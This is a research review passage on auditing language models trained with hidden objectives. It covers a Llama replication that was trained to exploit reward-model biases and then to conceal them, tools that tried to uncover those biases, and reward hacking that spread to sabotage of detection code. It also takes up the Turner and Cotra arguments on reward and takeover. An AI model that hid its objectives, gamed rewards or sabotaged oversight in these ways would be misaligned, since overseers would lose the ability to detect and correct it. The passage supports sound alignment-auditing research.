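Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's model, but they can examine a copy. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and released the result. (A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a known fault in order to study it.)

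They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers under instructions that produced more or less of the planted behaviour. A language model scored each answer by counting how many of the applicable made-up biases it exploited, and the team paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones. They did not use a reward model at any stage.

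Training rewarded the model for exploiting 46 biases. The team held out five others and removed any data to which they applied. The remaining bias was a claim that reward models give extremely low scores to answers acknowledging that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. This gave a model aiming for high scores a reason to hide that it was exploiting the other biases.

DPO made the model exploit both the rewarded and the held-out biases more often. Fine-tuning only on the high-scoring answers produced a model that generalised less well to the held-out biases. Since both methods relied on the same scores, the difference suggests that the training algorithm affects whether a policy learns separate habits or a common tendency behind them. But DPO also uses the low-scoring answers, so the two models did not learn from exactly the same data.

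One conversation shows the effect of the concealment training. In an answer about photosynthesis, the assistant gives an efficiency of 3.5% and adds "roughly 1:28 odds", which makes no sense for an efficiency. It ends by recommending documentaries, and the user asks why. Before the concealment training, the model attributed both oddities to reward model biases and cited the fictional Oxford study. Afterwards, it described the odds format as a helpful way to express probabilities.

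After this training, an automated interrogator almost never got the model to mention the biases, even when the interrogator knew what they were or could write the start of the model's reply. Two tricks that had worked on Anthropic's model, having it write the user's message and having it continue a third-person description, also failed almost completely. *Split Personality Training* (2026) repeated a simple test of this kind on the same model, which admitted to reward hacking 0% of the time. The paper also points out that reviewers can't recognise artificial biases as reward hacking from the answers alone. They may notice the chocolate, but they can't tell that it was rewarded.

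### Feature 30277

Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the replicated model with a sparse autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. Unlike the autoencoder in the auditing game, this one had not been trained on the synthetic documents. They summed each feature's activation on the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their DPO data, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

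One of these, number 30277, was active at the points in an answer where the model exploited a bias, such as population figures in brackets, unnecessary decimal points, film recommendations and encouragement to vote. It was also active where the synthetic documents described the biases or mentioned the Oxford study. These behaviours have little in common apart from the claim that reward models score them highly, so a shared feature is some evidence that the model had connected them.

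In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, and sometimes to text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on its usual label would have had little reason to suspect a hidden objective. The researchers knew the objective before they looked, did not run their own auditing game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know the objective. They also don't report testing whether suppressing the feature removes the biases together, which would show whether the behaviours depend on it.

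### Later audits of planted behaviour

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) suggests that auditors can uncover many of the model's habits without finding what connects them. It tested the replicated model with an adapter, a small set of added weights trained to make fine-tuned models describe what they have learned. Given 100 general questions, the model described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, including one that training had never directly rewarded. It never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models. The adapter had been trained on models with one planted behaviour each, so its training included no examples of describing a common cause.

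In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing methods on a larger set of models. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Half had learned their behaviour from documents that described it and half from conversations that demonstrated it. An automated investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right.

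With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Adding features from a sparse autoencoder helped little on any kind of model. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. On models trained with documents, the success rate with that tool was 83–87%, depending on how the team had trained them not to confess. The tool helped much less on models trained with demonstrations.

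These results make the auditing game's success look less general. Anthropic's model had learned about the biases from documents, and tools that look inside the network worked better on models trained that way. In one group of document-trained models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with demonstrations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. RLHF is more like training on demonstrations, because it rewards examples of a behaviour rather than describing it. But a small investigator may also have used the features poorly. The researchers found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the investigator overlooked or misread.

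Audits can work well when the model doesn't conceal anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without training them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. Anthropic also audits models with no planted fault, and looked for sycophancy and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before releasing it, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. Auditors of such models can't check their conclusions against a known answer.

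### Reward and goal

The held-out biases illustrate a wider objection to predicting behaviour from rewards. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reward is not a goal that training installs in a policy. He has methods such as PPO in mind. In the simplest method of this family, an answer $y$ changes the policy's weights θ in proportion to

$$\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

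where $\bar r$ is the average score and the second factor is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of $y$. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 3 gets twice as strong a push as one that scores 2. The score does nothing else. The policy doesn't receive it as an input, and the update strengthens whatever computation led to the answer.

In Turner's example, someone presses a button to reward a system each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to that action, which concern rubbish and bins. The button played no part in the decision, so Turner doesn't expect the system to end up valuing button presses by default.

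This objection is compatible with the formula for the optimal policy, which gives the probabilities of answers but not how a network arrives at them. If flattery raises the score, flattery should still become more common. The objection is to the further conclusion that the policy wants approval or high scores. A policy that flatters out of habit and one that flatters to please its grader can have the same probabilities on every training prompt, so we can't use the reward to tell them apart.

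In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) argues that training could favour the grader-pleasing policy because people sometimes reward the wrong answer. An honest policy then scores lower than one that understands its training and aims for reward. Even a small advantage would matter if training continued for long enough and the policy understood its situation well enough to exploit every mistake.

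Their disagreement depends largely on what a policy computes during training. An update can strengthen reasoning about reward models only if that reasoning takes place, and Turner doubts that it would by default. Anthropic's researchers gave their model the relevant beliefs by training it on documents about reward models. Their result shows that training can reinforce such reasoning once a model has those beliefs, which doesn't contradict Turner's claim about the default. The model also doesn't strictly pursue its own reward, since exploiting the held-out biases never earned it any.

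For a developer, the difference matters in new situations. Removing the incentive for flattery and retraining should reduce the flattery if it is a habit. But if the policy is trying to please graders, this repair removes one way of pleasing them, and the policy may switch to another as soon as it learns of one.

### The same cheating, framed differently

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence that similar rewards can teach different things. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to end the program early with a signal that the tests had passed.

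The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in ways the training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. In one test, the researchers asked it for help with code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF with chat prompts then made it behave well in chats, but the problems persisted in tasks where it acted on its own.

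The researchers then changed the system prompt during reinforcement learning to present reward hacking as acceptable, a technique they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining text associates cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens that conduct, while permitting the cheating breaks the association.

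Inspecting the reward would have revealed the same fault in both cases, because the tests and loopholes were the same. It would have correctly predicted the cheating but not shown whether sabotage would follow. That depended on the prompt, much as the system prompt affected how far the goblin habit spread in small models.

The experiment has limits as evidence about RLHF. The rewards came from programming tests, and the model had learned about the tricks from material the researchers supplied. Changing the prompt also changes the text that the policy conditions on, so the two training runs differ in more than framing. This is a reason to describe an incentive together with the prompts it applies to, which a table of score differences leaves out.

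### Looking for the feedback in the policy

If the reward doesn't determine what a policy learns, researchers can try to find what it learned by examining the policy itself. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations, caused by RLHF, that improves the model's performance on the training task. They aimed to infer the feedback from these activations and compare the result with the real feedback.

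In the first experiment, the researchers used PPO to train three models with 70 to 160 million parameters to write positive film reviews. The reward came from VADER, a dictionary of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. The researchers added up the ratings of the words in a text and divided by five, so they knew exactly the reward for each word.

They then took triples of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful", and encoded the model's activations on them with sparse autoencoders. They used the distance between the positive and neutral versions to estimate how strongly the model had learned to favour the positive word, and the negated distance between the negative and neutral versions to do the same for the negative word. They trained a linear probe to predict these estimates from the activations, and compared its predictions with the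 dictionary.

The probes' scores matched the words' ratings poorly. Kendall's τ was 0.093 for the best of the three models, so the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. The values for the other two models were 0.042 and 0.023, neither statistically significant. In one model, the probe gave "precious" a score of −0.81, although its rating is 2.7. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, and got 76–92% right depending on the model and the kind of word. But the researchers had supplied the plus and minus signs themselves, and a language model can distinguish "great" from "awful" without RLHF.

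The second set of experiments shows the same problem more clearly. The team used DPO to train four models to be helpful and harmless, and trained the same four to be toxic. Probes then classified texts as positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy in every case. For the toxic models, the researchers swapped the labels to make toxic texts positive, so a probe that only detects toxicity would get nearly everything right in both experiments, whatever the policy had learned to prefer. Running the same probes on the models before RLHF would show how much training had added, but the paper's only baseline is a regression with random weights.

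Removing features gives slightly better evidence. GPT-4 picked out features that seemed relevant to writing positive reviews, and the researchers set them to zero. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and did not change in the third. So some of these features affect the rewarded behaviour, though the effects are small and the researchers don't report what happens when other features are removed.

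Marks and colleagues also found that the probe's errors were smaller for words that the trained model produced more often. They suggest that the models may never have learned the finer differences in the reward. This makes sense, because training gives a model feedback only on the answers it writes.

### Tracking features through reinforcement learning

A newer study avoids some of these problems by comparing a model with itself at different points in training. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They saved the model every 50 steps up to step 600, which gave 13 versions including the original.

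Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version would have made comparison difficult, because feature 10 in one dictionary has nothing to do with feature 10 in another. The team instead trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the versions together. For each of its 12,288 features, they calculated the drift

$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(\text{end}) - \bar a_f(\text{start}),$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the feature's average activation. A positive drift means that training made the feature more active.

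Only about ten features changed much, mostly near the end of the network. Those that became more active responded to arithmetic operators, the markers around formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. Those that became less active responded to things such as the objects and units in a problem. About 86% of the total increase occurred within the first 50 training steps.

The reward explains this pattern, because it was 1 if the answer was correct and appeared inside a required tag or box, and 0 otherwise. Before training, the model often reached the right answer without putting it where the grader looked. The researchers therefore measured accuracy with and without the format requirement. They then added the directions of the amplified features to the original model's activations to see if this reproduced the effect of training. The figures are percentages.

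| Version of the model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Before training, with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Most of the improvement in reward came from formatting. Adding the features to the untrained model produced the same improvement, while adding random directions did not. (The abstract gives the recovered gain as around 80%, but by these figures it was 100%.) This is much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, because the researchers identified what training had changed and then caused the same change in behaviour without training.

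Longer training improved the model's accuracy as well as its formatting. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8% when correct answers in any format were counted. The team found a group of features that the model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing formatting features barely affected it. Yet boosting the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that reinforcement learning had added. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the original.

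The method may therefore work better for simple habits than for complex ones. An incentive to use a tag resembles the incentives to add headings or stock phrases that other researchers found in reward models. A general tendency to please graders would probably involve a longer computation, more like arithmetic than formatting, and adding a fixed direction might not reproduce it. The autoencoder also missed about half of the variation in the activations, which could include important changes.

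Du and colleagues used a program as the grader, so they could check their reading of the policy against a known rule, which researchers don't have when the grader is a reward model. One of their longer runs shows how much the findings depend on the prompts. On the training problems, the model's solutions shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than a tagged answer, and the reward stayed high. On two other sets of problems, the same model still wrote solutions of normal length. A researcher who looked only at the training problems would have concluded that the model had stopped showing its work.
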